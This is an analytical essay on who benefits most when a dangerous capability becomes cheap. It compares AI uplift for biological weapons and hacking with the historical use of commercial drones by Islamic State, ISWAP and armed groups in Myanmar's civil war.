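# Who Gains Most When a Dangerous Capability Becomes Cheap

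## What does it mean to gain from a cheap capability?

When a technology that can do harm becomes cheaper and easier to use, more people can get hold of it. Researchers in security studies and AI governance disagree about who benefits most, and they draw mainly on two cases. During the 2010s, small commercial drones became good enough for insurgents to turn them into weapons, and armies later adopted them too. Since about 2023, AI companies and governments have worried that language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could similarly make biological weapons and hacking accessible to more people. The possible main beneficiaries are much the same in both cases: unskilled individuals, organised groups that already nearly had the capability, and states.

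Islamic State, the jihadist organisation that held large parts of Iraq and Syria in the mid-2010s, shows why the answer is hard to guess. In January 2017 it released a video of modified hobby drones dropping small bombs on vehicles and crowds. Rassler (2018), in *The Islamic State and Drones*, repeats a description of the release device as something a "sophisticated high schooler could put together". The description came from Timothy Reuter of a drone industry association, whom the Combating Terrorism Center (2017), a research centre at the US Military Academy, had interviewed about the parts on Islamic State's shopping lists. Rassler counts 60 to more than 100 bombing flights a month by Islamic State in the spring of 2017. Although the skill needed to build the device was common, the organisation that gained from it also had captured factories, suppliers in several countries and printed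 forms for its pilots to fill in.

### Ways of measuring a gain

Uplift, the usual word for what a tool adds, is how much better a person or group does at a task with the tool than with the best alternative already open to them. It depends as much on the alternative as on the tool. A hobby drone that drops a grenade adds a lot for fighters with no aircraft and less for an air force with guided bombs. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, use the word more loosely, for the ability of AI systems to perform complex research tasks faster and with less human expertise. That definition describes the system and omits the user's other options, though they consider those later when discussing different users.

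There are at least four ways to measure uplift. Relative gain is the chance of success with the tool divided by the chance without it. Absolute gain is the chance with the tool minus the chance without it. Going from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 is a tenfold relative gain but an absolute gain of 0.9 percentage points. Going from 40% to 60% is a 1.5-fold relative gain but an absolute gain of 20 points.

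Public claims about AI often give the ratio without the starting point. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei wrote that by mid-2025 language models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several areas relevant to biological weapons. The claim deserves weight because Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies that measure these effects. But readers can't tell from the ratio alone how much the likelihood rose, since doubling a one-in-a-million chance adds far less risk than doubling a one-in-three chance.

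A third measure counts who goes from failure to success. It suits projects where partial progress is worth nothing to the person attempting them, and it depends heavily on where the analyst sets the threshold for success. The last measure, used when two sides are fighting, is the advantage the tool gives one over the other. If both armies become twice as good at destroying each other's vehicles, neither has gained on its opponent, although the vehicle crews on both sides are much worse off.

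### An invented project in five steps

An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose a harmful project has three knowledge steps, such as planning and diagnosing mistakes, and two hands-on steps. All five must succeed, and each succeeds or fails independently. A novice, meaning a person with no training or practice in the field, succeeds with probability 0.2 on each knowledge step and 0.1 on each hands-on step. A capable group, which has relevant training, money and organisation but lacks one or a few things it needs, succeeds with probability 0.7 on every step.

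Without AI, the novice's chance of success is 0.2³ × 0.1², or 0.008%, and the group's is 0.7⁵, or 16.8%. An AI model then raises the chance of completing each knowledge step to 0.8 for the novice and 0.9 for the group, but doesn't change the chances for the hands-on steps.

| Invented actor | Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Relative gain | Absolute gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.008% | 0.51% | 64-fold | 0.5 points |
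| Capable group | 16.8% | 35.7% | 2.1-fold | 18.9 points |

The novice has a much larger relative gain, but the group's absolute gain is more than 35 times the novice's. Only the group crosses a threshold of a one-in-four chance of success, while only the novice crosses a threshold of one in a thousand, because the group was already above it.

The novice's relative gain is 64, or four cubed, because the AI made each of three knowledge steps four times as likely to succeed. The hands-on steps cancel out of the ratio, so the relative gain would be 64 whether those steps were trivial or close to impossible. Absolute gain does depend on them. Even with perfect knowledge, the novice could succeed at most 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), while the group could reach 49%. A trial that covered only the knowledge steps would show the novice's 64-fold improvement but not the 1% ceiling.

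The ranking by absolute gain depends on the hands-on steps staying hard. If some later tool raised all five steps to 0.9 for everybody, the novice and the group would both end at 59%, a gain of 59 points for the novice and 42 for the group. A good part of the argument about AI therefore depends on whether it can help with the steps that people do with their hands.

Real projects also allow repeated attempts, which the example leaves out. A step with a 0.1 chance of success, tried ten times, succeeds at least once about 65% of the time if the attempts are independent. Often they aren't, because a person who lacks a skill tends to fail in the same way each time. Still, someone who can buy the materials, spend months on the work and accept the risk of discovery has a better chance than the single-attempt figures imply. Access to a language model does not provide the money or patience this requires.

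In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) use the same multiplication in a general model of biological risk. The model assumes that an actor's chance of success at each step follows an S-shaped curve and that powerful actors are far rarer than weak ones. When a project has many steps, the expected culprit is a powerful actor, even though weak actors are more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weaker actors quickly become the more likely culprits. A tool that removes steps may therefore change the ranking of likely culprits more than a tool that improves the odds at a few steps.

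In estimates meant for policy, too, the group that gains most depends on the measure. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, assumed what share of people in three groups could make a virus in a laboratory, before and after receiving coaching from a hypothetical AI system. The share rises from 20% to 40% among people with doctorates in laboratory biology, from 1% to 11% among those with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and from 0.1% to 1% among everybody else. People with doctorates have the largest absolute gain, at 20 percentage points, while those with bachelor's degrees have the largest relative gain, at 11-fold, just ahead of the tenfold gain among everybody else. These figures are one analyst's assumptions about a scenario, not measurements, and multiplying them by the number of people in each group changes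 the comparison again.

### Novices, capable groups or states

The argument that novices gain most assumes that lack of skill was holding them back. Amodei argues that the people able to release a plague are mostly highly educated, with stable careers and a lot to lose, and that very few of them want to kill strangers. The "disturbed loner" who does want to lacks the discipline or the training. Amodei fears that an AI model could guide a person of average ability through the whole process over weeks or months, much as technical support helps a customer fix a computer, and so give the loner the capability of a trained virologist.

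For that to happen, the model has to pass on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and find hard to write down. If the hypothesis is right, novices with AI should complete real tasks that similar novices without it cannot. Attacks should also start to come from people with no training and no organisation behind them. Such attackers should have appeared early with drones, because a teenager could manage the technical part.

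Amodei also gives what he considers the best objection, which is that bad actors may not use a capability available to them. Most disturbed individuals may lack the patience for a project that takes months, and they may not want a weapon that is likely to infect them. He considers this flimsy protection, since the motive has to arise only once. But the objection is about more than motive, because the project requires patience just as it requires money, and a loner may be short of both.

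Supporters of the capable-group hypothesis emphasise complementary inputs, the things a tool needs before it has any effect, such as supplies, trained people, money, space and command. A group that already has most of these can use a new tool at once, while a person who has none can do little with it. Chan and colleagues argue that in biology, organised groups can pool skills and equipment to turn information into operational capacity, while lone actors remain limited by expertise and physical execution.

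Richard Moulange, a biosecurity specialist at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, defended a version of this view in an interview with Robert Wiblin (2026). He distinguished five kinds of actor, from novices through highly capable individuals to three grades of group, and placed the most uplift roughly in the middle. Wiblin described an S-shaped curve of success against expertise, where people at the bottom fail however much coaching they get, people at the top succeed anyway, and advice most helps those on the steep part in between. The invented project shows the same pattern if we add a state that has a 0.95 probability of success on every step, which AI raises to 0.99 on the knowledge steps. The state's chance of completing the project rises from 77% to 88%, a gain of about 10 points, compared with 19 for the group and half a point for the novice.

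Wiblin added that the curve shifts with the difficulty of the task, so different people are in the middle for different tasks. For the hardest frontier science, perhaps only a state programme is close enough to benefit, while for a crude chemical attack it could be novices. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports similar hypotheses from experts, that some AI capabilities would help skilled individuals and groups of up to hundreds of researchers, while others would help skilled individuals, smaller groups and novices.

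"Capable" can mean expert or well organised. The horizontal axis of Wiblin's curve is expertise, so being a group does not by itself put anybody on the steep part. Moulange's evidence concerns biologists with doctorates, whereas Islamic State stood out for its organisation. A lone biologist with a doctorate has the training but no factory, while a militia may have the workshop and the money but nobody with laboratory experience. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that AI lets less-trained people do work once reserved for experts, but also that terrorist groups seldom have elite scientists or engineers and that experimenting exposes them to surveillance.

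The same question divides forecasts about hacking. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used language models to estimate how many more actors would attempt a type of ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. The estimates differed mainly over whether attackers were held back by a lack of technical expertise or by a lack of organisation and resources. Because the rationales came from models rather than human specialists, they clarify the dispute but are not evidence for either side. If the capable-group view is correct, successful use should be concentrated among actors with money, space and trained people, and novices in trials should improve at written tasks but then stall in laboratory work.

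The argument that states gain most depends on what happens over time. In *The Battle for Power on the Internet* (2013), Schneier argued that dissidents and other scattered groups used the internet first because they were nimble. Large institutions were slower, but once they had learned how, they had "more power to magnify". For example, Syrian dissidents organised on Facebook, and the government then used Facebook to find and arrest them. *The Quick vs the Strong* (Schneier, 2017) restates the pattern as a contest between nimble individuals who adopt a technology first and slower organisations that adopt it later. Both essays are about power in general and offer examples but no measurements.

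Chan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from biology. States may receive less relative uplift because they start from a high base, but a modest improvement can matter more in absolute terms when a state combines it with specialists, private data and advanced laboratories. This is partly because a state can do more with each success than a small group can, regardless of how likely success is. Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, quotes the biosecurity specialists Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson, who complain that the attention on lone attackers has left states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined".

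On this view, small actors should lead at first, then lose their lead as states copy the idea, mass-produce it and build defences. *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?* (Gartenstein-Ross, Shear and Jones, 2019) describes something like the first half of this pattern for violent groups. A group tries a new consumer technology and mostly fails, then improves as the manufacturer improves the product. States and technology companies respond in earnest only after the group breaks through. The paper leaves the outcome of that response open, whereas the state hypothesis predicts that small actors will lose their lead. Small actors can also copy states. The Combating Terrorism Center's *On the Horizon*, published in March 2025, argues that the war in Ukraine has put fast drones and coordinated mass attacks increasingly within terrorists' reach.

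Some of this disagreement is about how to measure gain, and some is about when to measure it. Novices could have the largest relative gain, capable groups the largest absolute gain, and states the advantage ten years on, since these claims are compatible. In the discussion under *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a 2026 forum post, a commenter stressed that novices far outnumber experts, and the reply was that experts gain earlier. But the hypotheses do conflict over what stops would-be attackers now. If they lack skill, making it easier to acquire should be enough to produce new attackers, whereas if they lack complementary inputs, it should mostly strengthen organisations that have those inputs.

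### Uplift trials and the drone record

For AI, the most direct evidence comes from uplift trials, which compare people who have an AI model with similar people who have only the internet. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025) reports a small pilot in a wet lab, where people handle real biological material. All the participants attempted the same complex but common procedure, some with ChatGPT o1 and the internet and others with only the internet, while the researchers watched how they worked. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) covers only computer-based work, on which participants could spend up to 13 hours. In terms of the invented project, computer-based trials measure the knowledge steps, and wet-lab trials include at least some of the hands-on steps.

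Studies define "novice" differently. Zhang, Knight and colleagues use it for people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* defines a novice as someone with less than undergraduate knowledge of biology, while Righetti's non-experts may hold an undergraduate degree. A physics graduate who has never worked in a laboratory is a novice by some of these definitions but perhaps not all, so two trials of "novices" may have tested rather different people.

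The record of drone use has no control group. Analysts can see who used drones and what followed, but they have to infer what the same fighters would have managed without them. The record also overrepresents organisations, because they leave documents and videos behind, while a lone user who tried and failed may leave nothing.

Most of the drones in that record fall into a few types. A quadcopter has four rotors and can hover, so its pilot can film a target or drop something from directly above it. A fixed-wing drone flies like an aeroplane and cannot hover, but usually travels farther. In one mission form that the Combating Terrorism Center studied, a fixed-wing drone was about eight kilometres from its launch point. FPV (first-person view) drones are small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers through the drone's own camera, usually straight into the target.

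The common defence against drones is jamming, which blocks the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and armed groups have had to respond to it. *The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026) reports that the Chin National Army, an armed group in Myanmar, has a dedicated drone unit that adds anti-jamming technology to off-the-shelf models. Anyone can buy a drone, but keeping it useful against an opponent who jams takes people who can go on modifying it, and they are harder to find than drones.

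## Why could Islamic State make so much of hobby drones?

Islamic State had been interested in drones for more than three years by the time its bombing videos made the news in January 2017. In June 2013 Iraqi authorities seized toy aircraft in raids on three workshops where, they said, militants were making chemical agents. Rassler counts this as the first publicly known discovery of an Islamic State drone, although it shows only that the group was interested in drones, not that it had flown any. There is better evidence of surveillance from 2014, when, according to Paterson and Khalil, the group used drones to scout Tabqa air base, a major Syrian military site, before capturing it. RANE, a risk-analysis firm, also dates the group's reconnaissance flights from 2014 and says the group used drone video to correct the aim of mortars, artillery and rockets.

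By 2015 Islamic State's drone pilots were filling in mission report forms. The Combating Terrorism Center studied 21 documents that the researcher Vera Mironova had obtained in the northern Iraqi city of Mosul while travelling with an Iraqi unit. Two are four-page mission reports from different provinces. The pilot had to name the crew and the location, complete an equipment checklist and state whether the mission had succeeded. The form listed six types of mission, two of them for armed drones. Both completed reports record training flights, so they are evidence that the group was planning in 2015 to bomb from drones, but not that it had done so.

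The first deaths came in October 2016, when Kurdish forces brought down an Islamic State drone and a bomb hidden inside killed two soldiers who had taken it back to their base to inspect. That trick stops working once soldiers learn to leave fallen drones alone, but dropping bombs from the air still works. The US military reported Islamic State doing this on 12 January 2017, twelve days before the group's own video.

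In January the US-led coalition was seeing about one drone a day. By the spring, as Iraqi forces fought to retake Mosul, Islamic State was carrying out 60 to more than 100 bombing attacks a month, according to Rassler. In June a soldier near Raqqa, the group's headquarters in Syria, told French journalists that drones had already bombed his side three times that morning and would do so 15 or 16 times by evening. By September the flights had nearly stopped. Hennigan (2017), in *Islamic State's Drone Operation Faltering, But U.S. Commanders See Broader Danger Ahead*, reported that US-backed fighters had seen small drones only seven times that month.

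These counts are rough. The Washington Times (2017) found that Islamic State websites had claimed more than 37 drone strikes in northern Iraq in the first half of February, but Iraqi media corroborated only 10 of them. The articles that Rassler cites for his monthly range date from February, before the peak. The September figure counts sightings, while the spring figure counts attacks. But the fall is too steep for these problems to explain. In June, one soldier expected more bombings in a single day than the total number of sightings that fighters across two countries reported in all of September.

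### What the organisation added

Rassler traces the group's purchases of drones and related equipment to at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. Nine companies in the United States and Canada sold components to a network run by two Bangladeshi brothers, Siful Haque Sujan and Ataul Haque Sobuj. The other seven sold complete quadcopters from Lebanon, Turkey, Uzbekistan, India and Kuwait. Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces weapons, identified these seven by working backwards from nine drones recovered in the field.

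The brothers ran technology firms as fronts, with headquarters in Wales and an office in Dhaka. On 24 March 2015 Sujan placed the same order for drone parts 12 times with one company, spending more than $16,000, and had everything sent to a Turkish town about an hour's drive from Islamic State territory. The purchases appear to have been legal.

There is little evidence that the brothers were responsible for the bomber fleet. An FBI agent told Rassler that the equipment they bought in 2014 and 2015 was probably meant for countering American drones. Their network matters more as an example of how the organisation survived losses. In December 2015, before the bombing campaign began, a US strike killed Sujan in Syria, and police in Britain and Bangladesh arrested several associates within days. Spanish police say that Sobuj had meanwhile rebuilt the business in Spain under another name, and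 kept sending drones and components until they arrested him in September 2017.

Islamic State could also manufacture weapons to a standard. When Conflict Armament Research inspected the group's rocket and mortar factories in Mosul in 2016, it found a "complex, centrally controlled industrial production system", in which several sites made parts to written specifications and inspectors approved the results. Rassler infers from the mission reports that the group took a similar approach to drones. The reports came from a brigade under the group's Committee of Military Manufacturing and Development. In October 2015 a provincial governor asked that committee to give his aviation brigade "whatever they need from you".

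The inference is reasonable, but the captured papers cover only part of the programme. Eleven of the 21 are equipment lists or purchase requests, in which the group requested fixed-wing aircraft but no quadcopters, the type that later did most of the bombing. The Combating Terrorism Center warns that the collection is probably a very small fraction of what existed. The papers show that the group had a staffed and funded drone office by 2015, but how it produced its bomber drones is less clear.

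Some of the drone staff came from abroad. Rassler mentions a Tunisian drone developer, and the group used Telegram channels to ask engineers and scientists for help. Two Bangladeshi fighters appear in the 21 drone documents, although the Combating Terrorism Center had found only three Bangladeshis in more than 4,500 of the group's personnel records. The Center suggests that the two may have had useful skills or known each other, or that their presence could be a coincidence. In any case, an organisation that attracts thousands of foreign recruits can search among them for an unusual skill, which a small cell cannot do.

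All of this depended on the territory Islamic State had conquered, which gave it factories, machinery and explosives that it did not have to buy, and enough time to use them. Mosul was also an unusually good place to fly short-range drones. RANE noted in February 2017 that enemy troops were often only a street or a river away, and that pilots worked from homes and mosques, where the civilians around them deterred airstrikes. The city was full of military munitions light enough for a small drone to carry. The drone budget was small by comparison, at thousands of dollars a month according to financial records left in Mosul.

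### A shock with few recorded deaths

General Raymond Thomas, who led US Special Operations Command, described a day in early 2017 when the Iraqi advance "nearly came to a screeching halt". About 70 drones flew within 24 hours, with 12 overhead at one point. Coalition jets controlled the sky above the drones, but troops on the ground could respond only with small arms. Thomas called this adaptive enemy the "most daunting problem" of 2016.

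Yet military officials believed that drone bombs had killed only a little over a dozen people in total and injured dozens more. If the group carried out even 60 attacks a month from February to June, that would be 300 attacks, or roughly one death for every 20 or 25. The injury figure may be too low. In February 2017, a surgeon in Mosul estimated that his hospital alone was receiving at least ten people a day with drone injuries, which would add up to more than 100 in under two weeks. The officials may have missed many civilians, or the surgeon may have been describing an especially bad period.

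Counting deaths from drone bombs also leaves out how drones helped Islamic State use other weapons. In Mosul, drone operators guided suicide drivers through damaged streets by radio or phone, and anyone those drivers killed would count as a car bomb victim. Islamic State already had mortars and rockets, which are more destructive than anything a quadcopter can carry. Compared with those weapons, drones mainly added precision and the ability to see the target.

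The group also forced its enemies to spend money. The Pentagon began a $700 million programme to counter small drones, at least tens of thousands of times what Islamic State seems to have been spending on drones in a month. That comparison somewhat overstates the group's effect, because the Pentagon was also concerned about drones from Iran, China and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah. Iraqi units had copied the bomb-dropping tactic by April 2017. So the group's advantage over its opponents, as distinct from the new ability itself, lasted months rather than years, and it did not stop Iraqi forces from retaking Mosul that summer.

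### What failed first

Commercial drones kept improving and stayed on sale after 2017, but Islamic State's ability to use them at scale collapsed. In the summer of 2017, American aircraft destroyed drone depots, workshops and pilot schools, and killed eight commanders who, US officials said, had obtained, armed and distributed the drones. The group was also losing its cities. RANE had predicted in February that drone strikes from Mosul would decline because a besieged force could not easily replace the drones it lost.

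Countermeasures complicate this account. The coalition was deploying more jammers, and by April 2017 DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, had programmed its aircraft not to fly over large parts of Iraq and Syria. The software restriction can't have been decisive by itself, since the soldier near Raqqa described daily bombing two months later. The effects of jamming are harder to separate from those of losing territory, because both increased over the same months. But the programme had survived the loss of a key buyer and his associates in 2015, and then shrank almost to nothing as the group lost its workshops, trained staff and safe places to fly, so the organisation seems to have collapsed before countermeasures made its drones unusable.

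Islamic State's organisation seems to have mattered more than the device itself. Supporters elsewhere could find videos and photographs of the device, and drones were easier to buy in Europe or the United States than in a besieged city. RANE expected someone to try the same thing, but doubted that the results would match those in Mosul. Light military munitions are scarce in the West, and Islamic State's supporters there had often failed to make reliable bombs, as had some of the professionals it sent to Paris in 2015.

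None of the attempts that Paterson and Khalil list came close to what Islamic State did with drones in Mosul. In 2023 British police arrested a doctoral student for building a drone for Islamic State with a 3D printer. The student presumably did not lack intelligence or the ability to learn. In 2024 American authorities arrested an Arizona teenager who, inspired by the group, had planned to attack a Pride parade with an explosive drone. In October 2025 Belgian authorities foiled a jihadist plot against elected officials that involved a drone.

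These cases are biased evidence because the plotters were arrested, and some might otherwise have succeeded. But avoiding the risk of arrest is one of the advantages of holding territory. Islamic State's engineers could work, test and fail for months in a city where their own side controlled the police, which a supporter in Britain or Arizona could not do.

Expert help from a distance was not enough either, in at least one case that did not involve drones. In 2017 Australian police arrested two brothers who were receiving instructions for a poison-gas device from an Islamic State "controller" in Syria. The group had also shipped them explosives for an earlier plot. Police said the brothers were still far from a working device.

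### Lake Chad after 2022

Affiliates with territory have done better. The clearest recent case is Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), a splinter of the Nigerian insurgency Boko Haram that fights around Lake Chad. ADF Magazine's *ISWAP Use of Weaponized Drones Alter the Battlefield in Lake Chad Basin* (2025) reports that ISWAP released surveillance footage of military camps in 2022. By 2023 it was testing whether drones could carry explosives, according to *ISWAP's use of tech could prolong Lake Chad Basin violence* from the Institute for Security Studies (ISS), a South African think tank. ISS dates the first armed attack to 24 December 2024, when ISWAP sent four drones with grenades against a Nigerian base alongside a ground assault. The combined attack injured at least five soldiers.

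*Drone Terror Rising* (Solano, 2026) reports that armed drones played a key role when ISWAP attacked Nigerian forces in four places at once in late October 2025. In January 2026, drones struck Nigerian troops advancing on one of the group's hideouts, according to ADF Magazine's *ISWAP Turns to Armed Drones* (2026).

An ISS study published in November 2026, summarised in allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) and based on interviews with former fighters and security sources, describes an organisation much like the one in Mosul. ISWAP's weapons-making began with equipment looted from a technical college in 2013, and the group now has purpose-built workshops on islands in Lake Chad, where its members arm commercial drones. Money and equipment reach it from the United Arab Emirates through currency traders in Nigeria and routes through Chad. Islamic State supplies guidance and funds. It also pays ISWAP's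 fighters for captured weapons using a fixed price list, according to another ISS analysis on allAfrica (2026).

ISWAP also has space to work in. Islamic State's affiliates in West Africa and the Sahel are asserting control over vast areas, according to a January 2026 United Nations report summarised by Security Council Report (2026). The ISS study contrasts ISWAP's discipline with the looser structure of its rival, the Boko Haram faction JAS, which preys more on civilians, but that comparison doesn't cover how well the two groups use drones.

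The timing is perhaps the best evidence that the device was not the main obstacle. Nearly eight years passed between Islamic State's first bombing video and ISWAP's first armed drone attack, although the two groups were allied and anyone could watch the video. Allen (2026), in *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars*, argues that easier access to drones has given nonstate actors an advantage. Easier access must have helped, but it does not explain why ISWAP took so long. In ADF Magazine, the researcher Vincent Foucher says former ISWAP fighters told him that Islamic State had been sending advisers, and he thinks the armed drones could be a result. Daily Sabah's *African insurgents take to skies with Ukraine-inspired drone tactics* (2026) emphasizes imitation of the more recent war in Ukraine. ISWAP could have learned from both the advisers and that war.

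How much ISWAP has gained is still in dispute. Foucher told DW, the German broadcaster, in April 2025 that its drone attacks were symbolic. By November 2026 the ISS researcher Taiwo Adebayo was more worried. ABC News' *A militant group in Nigeria ramps up homemade drones for attacks* (2026) quotes him as saying that the insurgents now share the state's advantage of bombing from the sky. According to the same ISS study, ISWAP has moved from looting drones to making them on a commercial scale, with its own specialists and no foreign state behind it. Adebayo's comparison probably goes too far if it concerns firepower, since a small drone carries a fraction of a military aircraft's load. But although the Nigerian and neighbouring armies have begun to use handheld jammers and train soldiers on radar, slow procurement is holding them back, so ISWAP may keep its advantage for longer than Islamic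 State did in Mosul.

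## Who gained from drones in Myanmar's civil war?

The resistance to Myanmar's military government kept a lead in drones for about three years, far longer than Islamic State did in Mosul. *The Growing Drone Wars In Myanmar* (Kannan, 2026) lists students, programmers, delivery riders and farmers among the early recruits. Together, these facts make Myanmar the best case for the claim that newcomers gain most from a cheap weapon.

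In February 2021, the army overthrew the elected government of Aung San Suu Kyi, then killed more than 500 people while crushing protests. Opponents of the junta formed hundreds of armed groups, many called People's Defence Forces. They joined a conflict that ethnic armies seeking autonomy had been fighting for decades. Arnold (2026), in *How Myanmar’s War Became the World’s Second Biggest Drone Fight*, puts the military's strength at 350,000 personnel, backed by jets and artillery. The new groups were short even of rifles and ammunition.

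### Students, gamers and a bus driver

Some of the new fighters began experimenting with cheap camera drones around September 2021. In The Diplomat's *Myanmar's Drone Wars* (2022), a member of the Karenni Generation Z Army recalls starting with a simple model that could not fly far. The resistance's first reported use of drones was in December 2021, in Pale township in the central region of Sagaing, according to *The war from the sky* (2025) by ACLED, which compiles reports of political violence worldwide. In interviews with activists, journalists and analysts for a master's thesis, *Adaptation and Innovation* (2024), Nyein Nyein Thant Aung heard that gamers were among the first to suggest drones and that others initially laughed at the idea.

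The rebels taught themselves largely from the internet. DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare* (2025) describes young people from the cities studying YouTube tutorials and footage of the war in Ukraine. A former long-distance bus driver led one unit, the Angry Bird Drone Rangers. The unit started with small scouting drones, then built larger armed ones with instructions from TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, according to Kannan.

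Groups also pooled what they learned. Shar Htoo Waw, which ACLED describes as a knowledge hub, trains drone crews and supplies them with materials, so a small unit presumably did not need its own engineer. Some of the money came from Myanmar's diaspora, whose support The Diplomat (2025) also credits. Arnold argues that the videos of drone attacks the groups posted on social media encouraged both donations and imitation.

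Although these people were new to war, many already knew something about the technology. The Diplomat mentions former engineering students and hobbyists, and Arnold notes that people in Myanmar had been flying Chinese farm drones before the war. In the eastern state of Karenni, an IT engineer in his twenties who goes by "3D" runs the drone unit of the Karenni Nationalities Defence Force, a group formed after the coup. The unit has about 60 people, and Geopolitical Monitor describes its jungle compound as having separate workstations for manufacturing, repairs and programming, each with a bomb shelter underneath. The bus driver is the closest to a novice who gained from drones, but even he led a unit rather than working alone.

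Some ethnic armies, which had land and guns, also gave the newcomers shelter and training, as The Star's *Taking the fight to the skies* (2023) notes. The newcomers could offer their skill with drones in return. Su Mon Thant, who wrote the ACLED study, told DW that this skill helped them win the respect and cooperation of these larger forces.

Groups with no aircraft gained a lot from drones. Drones let the new groups attack checkpoints and bases that they could hardly have damaged with rifles and roadside bombs. Fighters captured the town of Shadaw without a firefight or any casualties of their own, which ACLED credits to drones. But Arnold finds that most of the casualties the new groups inflicted still came from explosives on the ground. Drones did not make up for the groups' lack of artillery, and many local units could not coordinate a large offensive.

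Ambitious attacks also took a lot of preparation. In November 2024 resistance groups attacked an airbase and an infantry base in Meiktila, in central Myanmar, with 24 drones, damaging two aircraft and two weapons factories. According to ACLED, they had planned the operation for nearly a year and lost a dozen drones in trials and the attack.

### Operation 1027

Much older organisations made the most successful use of drones in the war. In late October 2023, three ethnic armies known as the Three Brotherhood Alliance launched Operation 1027, named after its starting date. They were the Arakan Army, the Ta'ang National Liberation Army and the Myanmar National Democratic Alliance Army. Arnold ranks them among the best-armed insurgents in the country, although ceasefires had kept them largely out of the fighting since the coup.

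The alliance had spent months buying drones in bulk from commercial sellers in China. Fighters from the People's Defence Forces who joined the offensive brought experience with drones. At least one of the alliance's three armies also had experience. *Adaptation and Innovation* lists the Myanmar National Democratic Alliance Army among the groups that flew drones for reconnaissance between 2013 and 2019. Some leaders of ethnic armies had hesitated to arm drones because they seemed expensive compared with guns and a software failure could waste the investment. Drone crews persuaded those leaders by showing that the aircraft worked in tests and in battle.

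In northern Shan State the army held hilltop bases and towns it had been fortifying for decades. Earlier resistance drone attacks had mostly been single strikes, but the alliance sent large numbers of drones against several positions at once, wearing down the defenders before infantry moved in. One soldier who retreated said the bombs fell "one batch after another like rain".

Estimates of the number of bombs are rough. Arnold thinks the alliance and its partners probably dropped more than 20,000, but takes the figure from DW, which does not say who counted them. *Too Little, Too Late* (Abuza and Nyein Nyein Thant Aung, 2025) gives 25,000, citing Reuters. These figures are good enough to show the scale of the bombardment but not to calculate how much each bomb achieved.

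The offensive captured 28 towns in northern Shan State and Mandalay Region, according to ACLED's *Ahead of elections, Myanmar’s military capitalizes on foreign support*. Other groups then attacked elsewhere, and by the end of 2024 the resistance as a whole held more than 40% of the country. Drones were only part of the reason. Arnold considers them essential, but also points to the army's three years of losses, careful coordination among the three attackers, and the artillery they captured and used against the next base.

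The People's Defence Forces had been using similar drones for nearly two years without taking territory on this scale. The comparison is imperfect because the army was weaker by late 2023 than when they started. Still, the alliance had money for bulk purchases, commanders who could run several attacks at once, and enough infantry to occupy a base after bombing it, all of which the newer groups lacked. The newer groups probably had the larger relative gain, since they had started with almost no way to attack from the air, but the ethnic armies used drones to capture far more territory.

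### Counting the strikes

By July 2025, ACLED had recorded more than 2,100 drone strike events by the resistance in more than 600 places, and more than 570 by the military in at least 340. ACLED counts several strikes on the same place on the same day as one event. It also classes strikes during active fighting as battles and leaves them out of these totals. The heaviest bombardments of Operation 1027 may therefore have added little to the resistance's total.

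*Drone arms race intensifies in Asia Pacific* (Su Mon Thant, 2026) counts 4,704 drone events up to October 2025, of which 1,688 occurred in battles and 3,016 were separate strikes. This later total is much higher than the July figures mainly because it covers more, including battles, so it does not mean that drone use suddenly surged.

Myanmar's place in the world ranking also depends on whether Ukraine and Russia are counted separately. ACLED does this and ranks Myanmar third, behind both. Arnold uses the same data but treats the fighting in Ukraine and Russia as one war, which moves Myanmar up to second.

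### The junta copies its enemies

Myanmar's army had owned drones for longer than most of the rebels. It imported 12 Chinese reconnaissance drones in 2014 and 2015, and first attacked with an armed drone in January 2020, according to Abuza and Nyein Nyein Thant Aung. But it neglected cheap commercial models for the first years of the war. Arnold blames old habits, slow central purchasing and the jets the army already had. The new resistance groups had no such habits to unlearn, which *Adaptation and Innovation* suggests is why they took up drones so readily.

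The junta quickly adopted armed drones after Operation 1027. A rebel in the southeast told The Japan Times (2024) that the junta started attacking with them around the beginning of 2024. They included the same kind of Chinese commercial drones that the rebels flew. In the middle of that year, the junta bought a first batch of 2,000 to 3,000 farm drones from China and fitted them for combat.

In July 2024 the junta set up a Directorate of Drone Warfare, which trains troops and works on new designs. An army general runs it rather than an air force officer, so that drones serve the troops at the front. According to Abuza and Nyein Nyein Thant Aung, a drone unit with similar leadership dates from early 2024, so the directorate may have expanded an existing unit. Training had begun in April 2024 with help from Russia, India and China.

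At the prices the rebels were paying, 3,000 farm drones would have cost the junta between about $9 million and $19 million, a small sum compared with the roughly $406 million of Russian weapons it bought between the coup and May 2023. Su Mon Thant told DW that while a resistance group tries to get two drones in three months, the military can order a thousand from China at once.

The improvised one-way attack drones that the junta used in October 2024 against a Karen headquarters near the Thai border had the same design and specifications as drones the rebels had long been making. Resistance fighters take this as proof that the junta copied them, but ACLED says both sides may have drawn on the same outside sources, probably including China. The evidence for copied tactics is stronger, because the junta began using commercial drones in large numbers only after the rebels had defeated it with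 them.

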